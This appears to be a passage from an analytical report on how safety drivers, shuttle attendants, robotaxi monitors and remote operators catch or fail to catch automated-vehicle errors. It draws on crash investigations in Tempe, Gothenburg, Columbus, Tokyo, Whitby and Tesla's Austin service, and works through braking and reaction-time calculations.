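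### Evidence that safety drivers prevent crashes

Judging all safety drivers by the Tempe crash, their best-known failure, would be a mistake. A crash like that gets a long investigation, but when a safety driver brakes in time, the only record may be a line in a company's log.

The clearest evidence that a person can keep watching comes from Google's drivers, who prevented 13 collisions, or about one every 33,000 miles, according to the company's simulations. If the crash in February 2016 was their only miss, they caught 13 out of 14 dangerous mistakes. The sample is so small that, at 95 percent confidence, their true miss rate could have been as high as three in ten. Google's cars needed a human more than three times as often per mile as Waymo's did in 2025, so Google's drivers had more reason to watch.

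Uber's record also contains some successes. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the Uber car. In one, an oncoming vehicle entered the Uber car's lane, and the safety driver steered away and hit a parked car, which was probably much better than a head-on collision. None of the 37 involved hitting a pedestrian, although Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times and often met people crossing away from crosswalks. Safety drivers may well have braked for some of those people, but the NTSB gives no count.

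More recent evidence is less encouraging. Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber in Dallas, had 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin between early December 2025 and May 2026, all while a person was monitoring the driving system, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. In videos of the crashes, federal investigators saw cars merge into other vehicles, fail to slow down behind them and hit stationary objects. One crash reportedly caused a minor injury.

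The monitors did not prevent these 16 crashes, but they may have prevented many others, which would not appear in a list of crashes. To estimate how reliable its safety drivers are, a company has to count both the crashes they prevented and the ones they missed.

### Keeping safety drivers attentive

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with several new measures against inattention. It also cut its maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Because Uber changed so much at once and drove so little, it would be impossible to tell which measure worked, even if no crashes followed. But the Tempe data allow a rough test of several of the measures against inattention.

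**A second person.** Uber put a second employee back in the passenger seat to log events and help watch the road, so the safety driver no longer had to look at the tablet. If two people each miss one failure in ten, and their lapses are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But two people on the same uneventful trips may become complacent together, and conversation can distract both. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that working in a team does not prevent automation bias. A person in the passenger seat also normally has no brake pedal and must first warn the driver, which uses up part of the few seconds available. The second employee is more certain to deter deliberate inattention, because few people would watch television at the wheel beside a colleague who is supposed to report them.

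A new camera system sounded a chime when the safety driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Its benefit in Tempe would have depended on how soon the chime sounded, because Vasquez looked down 6 seconds before impact and full braking had to begin about 1.1 seconds before impact.

| Chime after looking away for | Time left to look up, see Herzberg and brake |
|---|---|
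| 2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Even the 2-second setting leaves little time for someone who has just looked up and does not know what is happening. Reporting the alerts to the supervisor could have been more useful, since a 3-second setting would have produced about seven in the last three minutes and many more over the trip. A supervisor receiving them live could have ended the drive before the car reached Herzberg.

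Gaze monitoring cannot show whether a driver who faces the road is ready to act. The drivers who crashed near Gothenburg were looking straight at the object, so a camera would have recorded all of them as attentive.

**Shift limits.** Uber had allowed up to 10 hours of driving a day, with a break after at most 4.5 hours. It reduced this to 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2. Shorter shifts are a sensible way to reduce fatigue, but the new limits would not have affected the Tempe crash. Vasquez had started work about two and a half hours earlier but had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Participants in the 1993 experiment were already missing failures after 20 minutes. If attention fades that quickly on the road, two trained drivers would have to swap places several times within Uber's 2-hour limit. Swapping would address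 vigilance decline, but both drivers could still be complacent.

An outside review after the crash recommended **unannounced checks**, which are probably the cheapest measure on the list because Uber already had the camera and the video. Suppose that a safety driver uses a phone on every trip and supervisors review a random 2 percent of trips. After 73 trips, the chance that they have reviewed at least one is 1 − 0.98⁷³, or about 77 percent. Reviewing 5 percent would raise it to about 98 percent. The checks must be random, since managers who wait for a complaint will miss a driver who works alone. They must also continue throughout testing, because complacency can grow with every uneventful month.

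Uber's training programme before the crash lasted three weeks and included practice with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians. Afterwards Uber added more training on distraction and emergency manoeuvres. Practice helps people take over faster once they have noticed a problem, but there is much less reason to expect it to keep them watching, because experts often become complacent too.

None of these measures restores the unpredictability that kept laboratory participants checking. A company could hardly make its cars fail at random on a public road to keep safety drivers alert. It could stage surprise failures on a closed course, but drivers would know they were on a course. Automatic emergency braking that works independently of the driving system is a better safeguard against a lapse, because it keeps working when the driver's attention drifts.

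### Attendants with passengers to look after

A shuttle attendant's job resembles the harder condition in the 1993 experiment, in which people had other tasks besides monitoring. A safety driver can, at least in principle, just watch, but an attendant may have to answer questions, fasten a wheelchair or help somebody who has fallen, and cannot refuse to do so while the shuttle is moving.

These tasks also take the attendant's eyes off the road. If fastening a strap takes 10 seconds, a shuttle at 12 km/h travels 33 metres in that time, and a bus at 40 km/h travels 111 metres. Uber could discipline a driver for watching television, but an attendant who turns round to help a passenger is doing their job. A chime that sounded every time the attendant looked away would soon become a nuisance.

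Looking after passengers can make a rescue much less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, each of the five links in a rescue held 95 percent of the time, and the rescue succeeded 77 percent of the time. If an attendant spends a third of the journey on passengers, and failures happen at random, the chance that the attendant is watching when one occurs is at most 67 percent. With the other four links unchanged, the rescue succeeds at most 54 percent of the time. Attendants can do better if they save passenger care for quiet stretches of road, but a silent failure can also happen there.

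An operator can have the attendant do much of the passenger care at stops. The shuttle could wait until the attendant confirms that everyone is seated and every wheelchair is secure, and the attendant could then face the road with a hand near the stop button. This makes the trip slower, but the delay is reasonable on a short route. If a passenger needs help that cannot wait, the attendant could stop the shuttle before turning to them, where the road allows it.

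On a large or busy bus, one person is unlikely to do well at both watching the road and handling the secondary tasks. Uber's revised arrangement, which gives these jobs to two employees, would suit such a bus better, but it doubles the staff on a service whose promoters hope to save on drivers.

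## Can braking or taking control cause the accident?

An emergency override that stops a vehicle protects people when the driving system fails to brake. It doesn't help when the system brakes unnecessarily, because a stop button cannot release the brakes. A person would need an accelerator or some other way to cancel the braking. A sudden stop helped to cause a collision in Gothenburg in 2026, unlike in Las Vegas, where stopping only failed to prevent one.

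Taking control can cause an accident if the person steers or sets off at the wrong moment, sometimes in a mode that switches off the vehicle's automatic protections.

### The Gothenburg collision

On 25 May 2026, a tram ran into the back of a self-driving bus in central Gothenburg, about an hour after the bus began its first trip with passengers. Vy operated the bus, a Karsan e-ATAK like the one in Stavanger, with a safety driver. According to Magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026), the project had chosen the route of about 2.6 km after traffic on the original route proved too complex for the driving system.

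Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, released Vy's internal investigation in November 2026. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, summarises its findings. The bus was driving itself along Aschebergsgatan when an amphibious tour bus came the other way, and the safety driver braked lightly. The tour bus kept close to the centre line, and as it passed, the driving system stopped the bus abruptly, from 27 km/h to a standstill in 2.84 seconds. A tram was following about 12 metres behind at 28 km/h, and it was still doing about 22 km/h when it hit the rear of the bus. No one was seriously injured, but passengers went to emergency care on their own initiative for a check.

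These figures imply that the bus decelerated at an average of about 2.6 metres per second squared. If it braked at a constant rate, it covered almost 11 metres while stopping, which gave the tram driver a total of about 23 metres. The tram lost only 6 km/h before the impact, so its brakes cannot have been working for long. If they slowed the tram by 2 metres per second squared, they began to work a little over two seconds after the bus started braking. That is not unusually slow, since American road engineers allow ordinary drivers 2.5 seconds to react.

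Karsan blamed the tram for following too closely and said that the driving system "functioned as designed", according to Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision*. Vy's investigators also thought that the tram had probably been too close, but added that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. The short gap and the hard braking could both have contributed. A gap of 12 metres at 28 km/h is about a second and a half, which is enough only if the vehicle ahead does not stop abruptly, and a tram cannot steer around it. Even if the driving system did work as designed, its rules may have been wrong for a street with trams.

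Τα Νέα's *Σουηδία* (2026) reports that the bus carried a sign on its rear warning that it might brake sharply. Somebody in the project had therefore foreseen the danger, but the sign left it to everyone behind the bus to compensate for its braking. The tour bus passed close to the centre line, but it is less clear whether this made a hard stop necessary.

### Why the light braking changed so little

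In Gothenburg, the safety driver noticed the tour bus early and responded gently, but the driving system stayed in control and then braked much harder. In most of the failures described so far, the human noticed too late or did too little.

The Machine Record does not explain why the light press failed to end automated driving. Engineers can program a vehicle to respond to the brake pedal in at least three ways:

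- Any press ends automated driving.
- Only a firm press ends it.
- A press adds braking, while the driving system keeps steering and can brake harder.

The Gothenburg bus evidently did not work in the first way. Other systems commonly have a threshold. Kia's car manual page *Deactivating Emergency Stop* describes a function that ends when the driver steers or presses the brake pedal "strongly", among other actions. The comparison is loose because that function is for a driver who may have stopped responding.

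A threshold helps prevent safety drivers from switching off automated driving by accident, since they often keep a foot just above the brake. If the slightest touch were enough, a bus moving at 27 km/h could travel 7.5 metres every second with nobody steering until the driver noticed. But with a threshold, a driver who has pressed the pedal may wrongly believe they are in control. There is no evidence that the Gothenburg driver made this mistake, but a distinct sound and a dashboard light whenever control switches between the driver and the system would make it less likely.

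After the hard braking started, the safety driver had very little time to correct it. By a rough calculation from the same figures, the tram driver would have had enough room to slow down if the safety driver had cancelled the braking after one second and rolled on at about 17.5 km/h, but not if the safety driver had taken two seconds. In about a second, the safety driver would have had to recognise that the stop was unnecessary, check that the lane ahead was clear, remember the tram and move a foot to the accelerator. Google's safety drivers needed 0.83 seconds on average just to take over after an alert.

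The driver could therefore realistically have prevented the collision only by taking control before the tour bus reached them, but did not do so. Magyarbusz.info, relaying the Swedish trade publication Bussmagasinet, reports that Vy's risk assessments had already identified this kind of traffic situation, and that one of the most critical safeguards was for the safety driver to take control.

But the driver slowed down a little, as most careful drivers would when a wide vehicle approaches. To follow the plan, the driver had to treat an ordinary street scene as critical before anything had gone wrong. Drivers are unlikely to do that if they are told only to take over in critical situations. A specific instruction, such as to take over whenever a wide vehicle approaches and a tram is close behind, is much easier to follow and practise.

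### The withdrawn permit

Ålandstidningen's *Självkörande buss krockade* (2026) reported on 3 July that Transportstyrelsen had withdrawn the test permit. The agency's investigator, Magnus Sjönnebring, said the collision contributed to the decision but was not the only reason, according to Omni's *Självkörande buss i Göteborg får tillståndet indraget efter krock*.

The agency had found problems before the bus carried any passengers. Magyarbusz.info reports that these concerned how the bus behaved in certain traffic situations and how well the safety driver could intervene. The project made several changes, but the agency concluded from the collision that the changes had not removed the risks. The agency was right to look beyond who was at fault, because a tram driver's mistake does not affect how well the bus's safeguard works.

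The bus had also been in an earlier incident, which led to a damage claim, during a low-speed test drive on the original route in October 2025. Vy asked Adastec, which supplies the driving system, whether the problem could be confined to obstacle avoidance and whether it would be safe to continue after replacing the mount of a laser sensor. According to The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg*, the released report neither describes the incident nor includes Adastec's answers. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the October incident had anything to do with the braking in May.

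The trial was supposed to last until 31 July 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Self-driving bus in Sweden crashes with tram on first day*. Västtrafik, the regional public transport company, has since ended the city-centre part and hopes to continue testing in another form. Its project leader, Per Nyrenius, said that traffic in central Gothenburg is too complex for the current technology, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*. That is a fair conclusion about the driving system, but it omits that the safeguard, which depended on a person, also failed when it was needed.

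### Injuries inside the vehicle

A sudden stop can hurt people even without a collision. On 20 February 2020, a shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, had just pulled away from a stop and was travelling at 7.1 mph (11 km/h) when it braked abruptly. One of its two passengers slid from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. EasyMile made both this shuttle and the Forus shuttle.

The stop also threw the standing attendant off their feet mid-sentence. *EasyMile autonomous shuttles barred from carrying passengers* (Duncan, 2020) describes this from onboard footage. If the shuttle had then needed a human to press a button or pick up a controller, the attendant could not have done so.

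The shuttle stopped with no obstacle in its way. Smart Columbus, the city's mobility programme, explains in *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024) that the steering deviated slightly, much as a steering wheel might slip in a driver's hands. The shuttle's software checks a set of conditions, which EasyMile calls the safety chain, and stops the vehicle when one of them is no longer met. Smart Columbus had run 115 safety and operational tests before the service opened that month.

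Five days after the fall, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states. The shuttles could still use the roads without passengers (Insurance Journal, 2020). In May 2020 the regulator set out its conditions for lifting the suspension (Smart Cities Dive, 2020). The plan that EasyMile developed with NHTSA included seat belts, warning signs, spoken reminders about sudden stops, more training, monitoring of attendants' performance and a different remote control for manual driving. EasyMile also modified the safety chain to make sudden stops rarer.

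EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" and noted that subways and trams sometimes brake more abruptly. A steering fault can be dangerous, and the software could not determine how serious this one was. But at 11 km/h the shuttle could have braked gently and still stopped within about 4 metres. Nothing was in its way, and the hard stop shortened the stopping distance by perhaps two or three metres but caused an injury.

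How gentle a stop has to be depends on whether passengers are standing. A simple calculation gives a starting point. A person who stands still, faces forward and holds on to nothing begins to tip over when the deceleration exceeds

a = gb/h

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared, b is the horizontal distance from the person's centre of mass to the tips of the toes, and h is the height of the centre of mass. With b = 12 cm and h = 1 metre, the threshold is about 1.2 metres per second squared. If the passenger has one foot well forward, so that b is 30 cm, it rises to about 2.9.

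This is a calculation for a rigid body, not a measured limit. Real passengers can bend, take a step or grab a pole, but they need time to do so, so braking that builds up slowly is safer than braking that reaches the same strength at once. Older passengers and people carrying bags will often be less able to do this. Jenssen and Moen's threshold for hard braking in a shuttle, about 2 metres per second squared, lies between the two calculated values, and the Gothenburg bus exceeded it.

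Seats and seat belts help, but they don't prevent every injury. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* relays TechCrunch's findings from US workplace injury records. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, and hard braking caused most of them. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Some of Zoox's abrupt stops were for debris that did not exist, and others happened when an internal problem shut down the driving system completely.

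According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, records from 2024 and 2025 list at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving. Zoox points out that this is a small number for the millions of miles its fleet has driven, and that hard braking is sometimes necessary. One of the worst injuries, which kept a Waymo driver off work for 175 days, happened when the car braked for children in its path. If the children were in danger, the car was right to stop despite the injury, whereas the stops for imaginary debris protected no one.

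The steering wheel caught and bent another Waymo driver's hand when the car unexpectedly reversed and the wheel turned rapidly. Safety drivers keep their hands close to the wheel so they can take over quickly, but this means the driving system can hurt them if it turns the wheel suddenly.

### Accidents under manual control

On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette, a self-driving shuttle that Toyota had adapted for the Tokyo Games, struck a visually impaired athlete at a pedestrian crossing in the Paralympic village. According to CarSifu's *Toyota halts all self-driving e-Palettes after Olympic village accident* (2021), the shuttle had stopped at a T-junction and was about to turn under the attendant's joystick control when it hit the athlete at 1 or 2 km/h. Toyota suspended all e-Palettes in the village and began its own investigation alongside the police investigation (Toyota, 2021).

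The athlete, Aramitsu Kitazono, walked back to his residence but had to withdraw from the judo event because of cuts and bruises. Kelly's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* reports that, by the following Monday, Toyota had found that the vehicle's sensor detected the pedestrian and triggered the automatic brake, and that the attendant also applied the emergency brake. The vehicle still touched Kitazono before it stopped completely.

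At 2 km/h, even moderate braking stops a vehicle within about 10 centimetres, so the brakes must have come on very late, or the athlete walked into the remaining gap. In the second an attendant might need to react, a person walking at 4 km/h covers more than a metre and the shuttle covers about half a metre. An emergency brake adds little protection at such close range. The attendant could have prevented the collision much more reliably by waiting until the crossing was clear.

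Toyota's changes mostly addressed that earlier decision. The company put two safety staff on board instead of one to look out for pedestrians, gave attendants control over the vehicle's speed, made the warning sounds louder and raised the number of guides at busy crossings from 6 to 20. The guides and the second lookout were sensible, since one attendant can hardly watch both sides of a wide vehicle while working a joystick. The louder sounds also made sense, because visually impaired people in particular may depend on hearing a vehicle that is about to move.

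Toyota's chief executive, Akio Toyoda, concluded that autonomous vehicles were "not yet realistic for normal roads". That may have been true in 2021, but this accident is weak evidence for it because a human was driving.

A more serious accident happened on 16 December 2021 in Whitby, Ontario. A Local Motors Olli shuttle went out of control, crossed the oncoming lane and hit a tree, according to the police release in *Durham Police* (Today's Northumberland, 2022). The attendant, who was 23 and alone on board, was taken to a trauma centre with life-threatening injuries. Durham Region Transit, which had made the shuttle part of its regular network, later said it expected the attendant to recover fully.

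The police found that the shuttle had been in manual mode before and during the crash. Global News quotes their statement that the hazard mitigation systems designed for autonomous mode "were disabled at the time of the collision". By taking control, the attendant lost whatever protection those systems offered, though manual mode alone does not explain why the shuttle left the road. The lost protection matters only if the systems could have slowed or stopped a shuttle that was leaving its lane, which is plausible but unproven.

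insauga's *Whitby autonomous bus was in manual mode at the time of crash* (2022) gives the shuttle's maximum speed as 20 km/h. If the limit also applied in manual mode, hitting the tree at that speed was roughly like falling from a height of 1.6 metres, which can badly injure somebody who isn't strapped in. A low speed protects people outside a shuttle more than an attendant who is standing up in it.

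In the same period, Local Motors supplied an Olli 2.0 for a trial in Toronto. The city required much the same backup, an attendant who was always on board and could take manual control. After Whitby, a city relying on such an attendant had good reason to ask which safety systems would still work under manual control.

The accidents in Tokyo and Whitby are little evidence of how often braking or taking control causes an accident. The attendants at Forus often switched between automated and manual driving without an accident. Comparing the two modes would require knowing how far shuttles drove in each, and manual driving would still look worse than it is because attendants take over in the hardest places.

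### Stopping sooner or more gently

A vehicle that brakes harder stops in a shorter distance, but it is more likely to throw its passengers and gives anyone behind less room to stop. The table applies this to Gothenburg, assuming that the bus brakes at a constant rate from 27 km/h and that the tram, 12 metres behind at 28 km/h, begins to brake 2 seconds later. Decelerations are in metres per second squared.

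| Deceleration of the bus | Distance the bus needs to stop | Deceleration the tram needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (a standing passenger may start to tip) | 23 m | 1.5 |
| 2.0 (hard for a shuttle) | 14 m | 2.9 |
| 2.6 (the average in Gothenburg) | 11 m | 4.3 |
| 5.0 | 6 m | 15 (impossible) |

With the gentlest stop, the tram could have braked only slightly harder than the bus. But gentle braking would be dangerous if somebody had stepped into the road. With a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, the bus would stop in time if it braked at 2.6 metres per second squared, but at 1.2 it would hit the pedestrian at about 19 km/h.

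Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hard stop in 20 causes a minor injury, and that hitting a pedestrian is 200 times as bad as such an injury. A hard stop is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 4,000 chance of saving a pedestrian, so even a doubtful detection usually justifies one. But a driving system that made 4,000 needless stops would injure about 200 people, so engineers need to reduce false alarms instead of weakening the brakes. Making the software pause before it brakes doesn't solve the problem either, as Uber's one-second delay in Tempe showed.

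Slowing down earlier avoids much of the dilemma. To stop at the gentlest rate in the table, the Gothenburg bus would have had to start braking 13 metres, or about 1.7 seconds, sooner. The safety driver had already begun to slow down for the tour bus, which suggests the hazard was visible in time for a gentler response. A driving system could also account for the traffic behind it. It should still brake hard for a person in its path, but if a vehicle is only close to the centre line, a tram 12 metres behind is a good reason to slow down more gradually.

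The same reasoning applies to stop buttons. The attendants at Forus used their soft stop far more often than the red button. An attendant who has only a hard stop must choose between risking a fall on board and waiting to see whether the shuttle brakes by itself. Many will wait, which uses up the time the button is supposed to save.

### What manual driving requires

An operator who relies on staff to take control should give them a view in every direction the vehicle can move, including behind it. Staff also need a way to both apply and release the brakes, and a clear signal of whether they or the driving system are in control. An attendant who may have to drive should have a seat with a belt, because the Columbus attendant could not stay upright during a stop from only 11 km/h.

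Automatic braking and speed limits should normally stay on in manual mode. They were not enough to prevent contact in Tokyo, but they would give an inexperienced driver a chance to correct a mistake. There has to be a way to switch them off deliberately, because a shuttle that has stopped for steam or a faulty sensor may otherwise not move under manual control either.

Training has to cover ordinary driving, such as setting off, turning and parking, because attendants who take over only in emergencies get little practice at it. It should also cover the situations where the operator's risk assessment relies on the attendant taking over. In Columbus, attendants received extra training in recognising conditions that could cause a sudden stop and adjusting before the vehicle brakes. This is probably more useful than practising fast reactions, because the Gothenburg driver would have needed to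 act before the hard braking began.

Staff also need to know what to do after the vehicle has stopped. In Columbus the attendant restarted the shuttle to get it out of the road while the passenger who had just fallen protested. Smart Columbus then told attendants not to move a shuttle after an incident unless a supervisor or the police instructed them to, and then only in manual mode. This allows time to check for injuries and damage. But the rule needs an exception for a shuttle that has stopped in front of an approaching tram or truck, where waiting for permission could lead to a collision.

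## What can people do without a steering wheel or pedals?

In many robotaxis, nobody can steer and brake as the safety driver in Gothenburg could, so no safety monitor, passenger or remote operator could swerve around somebody who steps into the road.

### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of each Model Y. The monitor had a "Stop in Lane" command on the centre touchscreen. Riders could only call support or ask the car to pull over, according to Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features*.

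Teslarati's *Watch the first true Tesla Robotaxi intervention by safety monitor* (2025) describes a passenger's video of a monitor using the command less than three days after the launch. A UPS truck was parking at the side of the road while the Tesla's steering wheel turned sharply towards the same space. The monitor pressed the button, and the passenger ended the ride there. The command suited this problem because the monitor could see the truck and stopping removed the danger. But the car might have stopped by itself a moment later, so the video doesn't prove that the monitor prevented a collision.

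Stopping in the lane is a much worse response on a fast road, which fits Tesla's stated reason for later moving monitors to the driver's seat on some trips. From January 2026, Tesla ran some of its Austin cars with no employee on board. In April it opened services in Dallas and Houston without monitors, and in September it launched the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals.

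### Crashes with a monitor on board

Companies that run driving systems on US roads must report crashes to the regulator, NHTSA. Tesla at first kept its crash descriptions confidential, but in May 2026 it released them for all 17 Robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarises them, and *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) stays closer to Tesla's wording. A safety monitor was in the car during every crash, and the average speed was about 6 mph.

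The table sorts the 17 crashes by whether a stop command could have helped. The sorting is a judgement based on short narratives that Tesla wrote.

| What happened | Crashes | Could a stop command have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was standing still or creeping at 2 mph | 7 | No |
| The Tesla touched a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a curb or a parked tow truck | 5 | Yes, if the monitor saw the problem in time |
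| A dog or a reversing car moved towards the Tesla, which was already slowing down and steering away | 2 | Perhaps, if the monitor had pressed it earlier |
| Uneven pavement punctured a tire, which then hit a curb as the Tesla pulled over | 1 | Not with the puncture, but possibly with the curb |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into a fence or a barricade | 2 | Only if the command also overrides a remote operator |

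A stop command had a clear chance of helping in only five of the 17 crashes. Even in those, stopping in time would have been difficult. If the monitor takes one second to respond and the car then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 4 metres to stop from 6 mph, the speed at which it hit the chain. It needs about 19 metres from 18 mph, the speed at which a mirror hit the trailer hitch. The monitor would have had to see from that distance that the mirror was going to touch a hitch sticking out into the street. A safety driver could have steered slightly to one side.

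In two of the five crashes, the car was reversing at 1 and 2 mph. A monitor could have stopped it within about a metre, but only if they were watching the area behind the car.

Tesla has since filed more reports, and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* counts 22 crashes in total. In one of them, a Tesla in Dallas turned into a parking lot in May 2026 and hit a thin metal chain at 5 mph. The earlier crash with a chain in Austin was very similar, but that car had a monitor, whereas the Dallas service had started without them.

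Like the list of Avride's crashes, these records leave out any crashes the monitors prevented. The UPS truck incident is public only because a passenger was filming. Suppose the five crashes in the table were the monitors' only misses. The crash reports would look the same whether the monitors had prevented five other crashes (half of the dangerous mistakes) or 95 (95 percent).

To find out, outsiders would need a record of every use of the stop command. Comparing cars with and without monitors would also help, but only if outsiders knew how many miles each group had driven on similar roads.

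### One crash per 57,000 miles

In February 2026 Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, almost four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. The estimate is based on 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles (Grzelewski, 2026, *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*).

The estimate counts only paid miles, but according to the crash narratives, the car had no passengers in at least seven of those 14 crashes. If the cars also drove a hypothetical 400,000 miles without paying passengers, the rate would be one crash per 86,000 miles. The estimate is also uncertain because there were so few crashes. Even if the mileage is right and crashes happen at random, the true rate could range from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, at 95 percent confidence.

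The comparison with human drivers is even weaker. PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* points out that robotaxi companies report many more minor incidents than human drivers do, because people tend to report a crash only when there is significant damage or an injury. Few drivers would report touching a curb at 2 mph in a parking lot. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Grzelewski, argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

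Other drivers caused many of these crashes, as Tesla's defenders also point out. But human drivers get rear-ended too, so it would be unfair to leave such crashes out only for Tesla.

The monitors bias the estimate in Tesla's favour. The 14 crashes happened even though a monitor could command the car to stop, so the driving system alone might have had more. The estimate is therefore unreliable both for comparing Tesla with human drivers and for judging how safe its cars are without a monitor.

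### Advising a vehicle and driving it

A remote operator can advise a vehicle by answering a question or suggesting a path, while the driving system stays in control, or can drive it by steering and braking from camera images.

Aurora lets people advise its driverless trucks but not control them. A truck requests help with a problem such as an unusual road closure, and follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). If nobody answers, the truck should still make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Zoox, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility describe similar arrangements in their own letters to Senator Markey. Stavanger's control centre reportedly approves lane changes in a similar way.

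Delay on the data link is a smaller problem when a remote operator advises the car than when they drive it. Waymo describes a case in which a remote operator suggested a route and the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route. The car's own sensors had detected the cyclist, so the slight delay in the suggestion didn't matter. A remote driver sees only the delayed picture, and every correction also reaches the car late.

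Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. A full answer takes seconds, because the operator has to look at the scene and respond. Waymo also says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

The worst delays are longer than these medians. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports maximums of 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility, neither of which drives its vehicles remotely. Tesla does drive remotely, but it gave the office no figure. Delay was also why Navya never drove its Las Vegas shuttle remotely from Lyon.

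Wrong advice can still be dangerous. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote operator in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered "No", and the car illegally passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

A faster connection would not have corrected that answer. The companies' main safeguard is that the driving system can reject bad advice, but this also works less well here. A car can reject a path when its sensors show a cyclist in the way. The school bus question was sent to a human because the system needed a human's judgement, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. For questions like this, a company could require a second operator to agree before the car moves, since waiting a few more seconds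 behind a school bus does almost no harm.

Companies say little about how much their vehicles depend on advice. Motional told the senator that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. This suggests that its cars have become better at driving around such obstacles. But the total number of interactions is unknown, so these percentages don't show whether the cars need help less often.

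### Three crashes under remote driving

Tesla's remote operators have crashed a car at least three times:

- **July 2025, Austin.** A car had stopped at the side of a street and would not go on, so the safety monitor requested support. The remote operator turned left across the street, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla reported a minor injury.
- **January 2026, Austin.** A monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote operator drove straight ahead and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph.
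- **May 2026, Houston.** A remote operator was getting a car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

In a March 2026 letter to the senator, Tesla called remote driving a last resort. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph, after the system has checked the connection and the state of the car. The low speed limit greatly reduces the harm from a crash. It is unclear whether the same limits applied in July 2025, but all three crashes happened below 10 mph.

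Delay alone probably doesn't explain these crashes. Even with a delay of 300 milliseconds in each direction, a car travels only 2.4 metres at 9 mph, or about half a metre at 2 mph, before a command based on the latest picture takes effect. An operator who had noticed the barricade from ten metres away would have had room to stop.

A limited view is a more likely cause, at least in Houston, where grass or the slope may have hidden the stump. A driver in the car can lean forward, look down beside the wheels and feel the car begin to climb a curb, while a remote operator sees only what the cameras show and can't feel the car move. Tesla doesn't give a cause in its narratives, so this is a guess.

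In both Austin crashes, a monitor was in the car and may have had a better view than the remote operator. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says the monitors were behind the wheel, where they could have braked. In its crash narratives, Tesla says only that a monitor was present. If the monitors were in the passenger seat, their best chance of preventing the crashes was the stop command, but Tesla's accounts don't make clear whether it works while a remote operator is driving. The command should work then, and the monitor and remote operator should be able to talk to each other before the car moves.

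Tesla's crash reports don't show how often remote interventions end in a collision, because they would rarely include one that didn't. Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision is therefore unsurprising. Three crashes would be alarming if there had been 50 remote drives but not if there had been 50,000, and Tesla does not publish the total.

Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stuck car. A specially trained remote operator can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it out of a lane on a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

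Without remote driving, a car must often wait until somebody arrives to move it. Tesla argues that its method avoids this wait when a car is in a bad position. That is a good reason to drive a car remotely out of a busy lane, but a much weaker one on a dead-end street, where it could probably have waited safely.

### What passengers can do

Passengers in current robotaxis can end a ride, but most of their controls send a request that the driving system carries out when it finds a suitable place. Waymo's *In-car features*, Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describe the following controls:

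| Control | What happens | Where the vehicle stops | What takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: "Pull over" in the app or on the screen | The ride ends early, unless the rider cancels the request | A safe spot that the car finds | Finding the spot |
| Zoox: "Pull Over" on the touchscreen | Support staff talk to the riders to confirm the request | The earliest safe place | The conversation, then finding a place |
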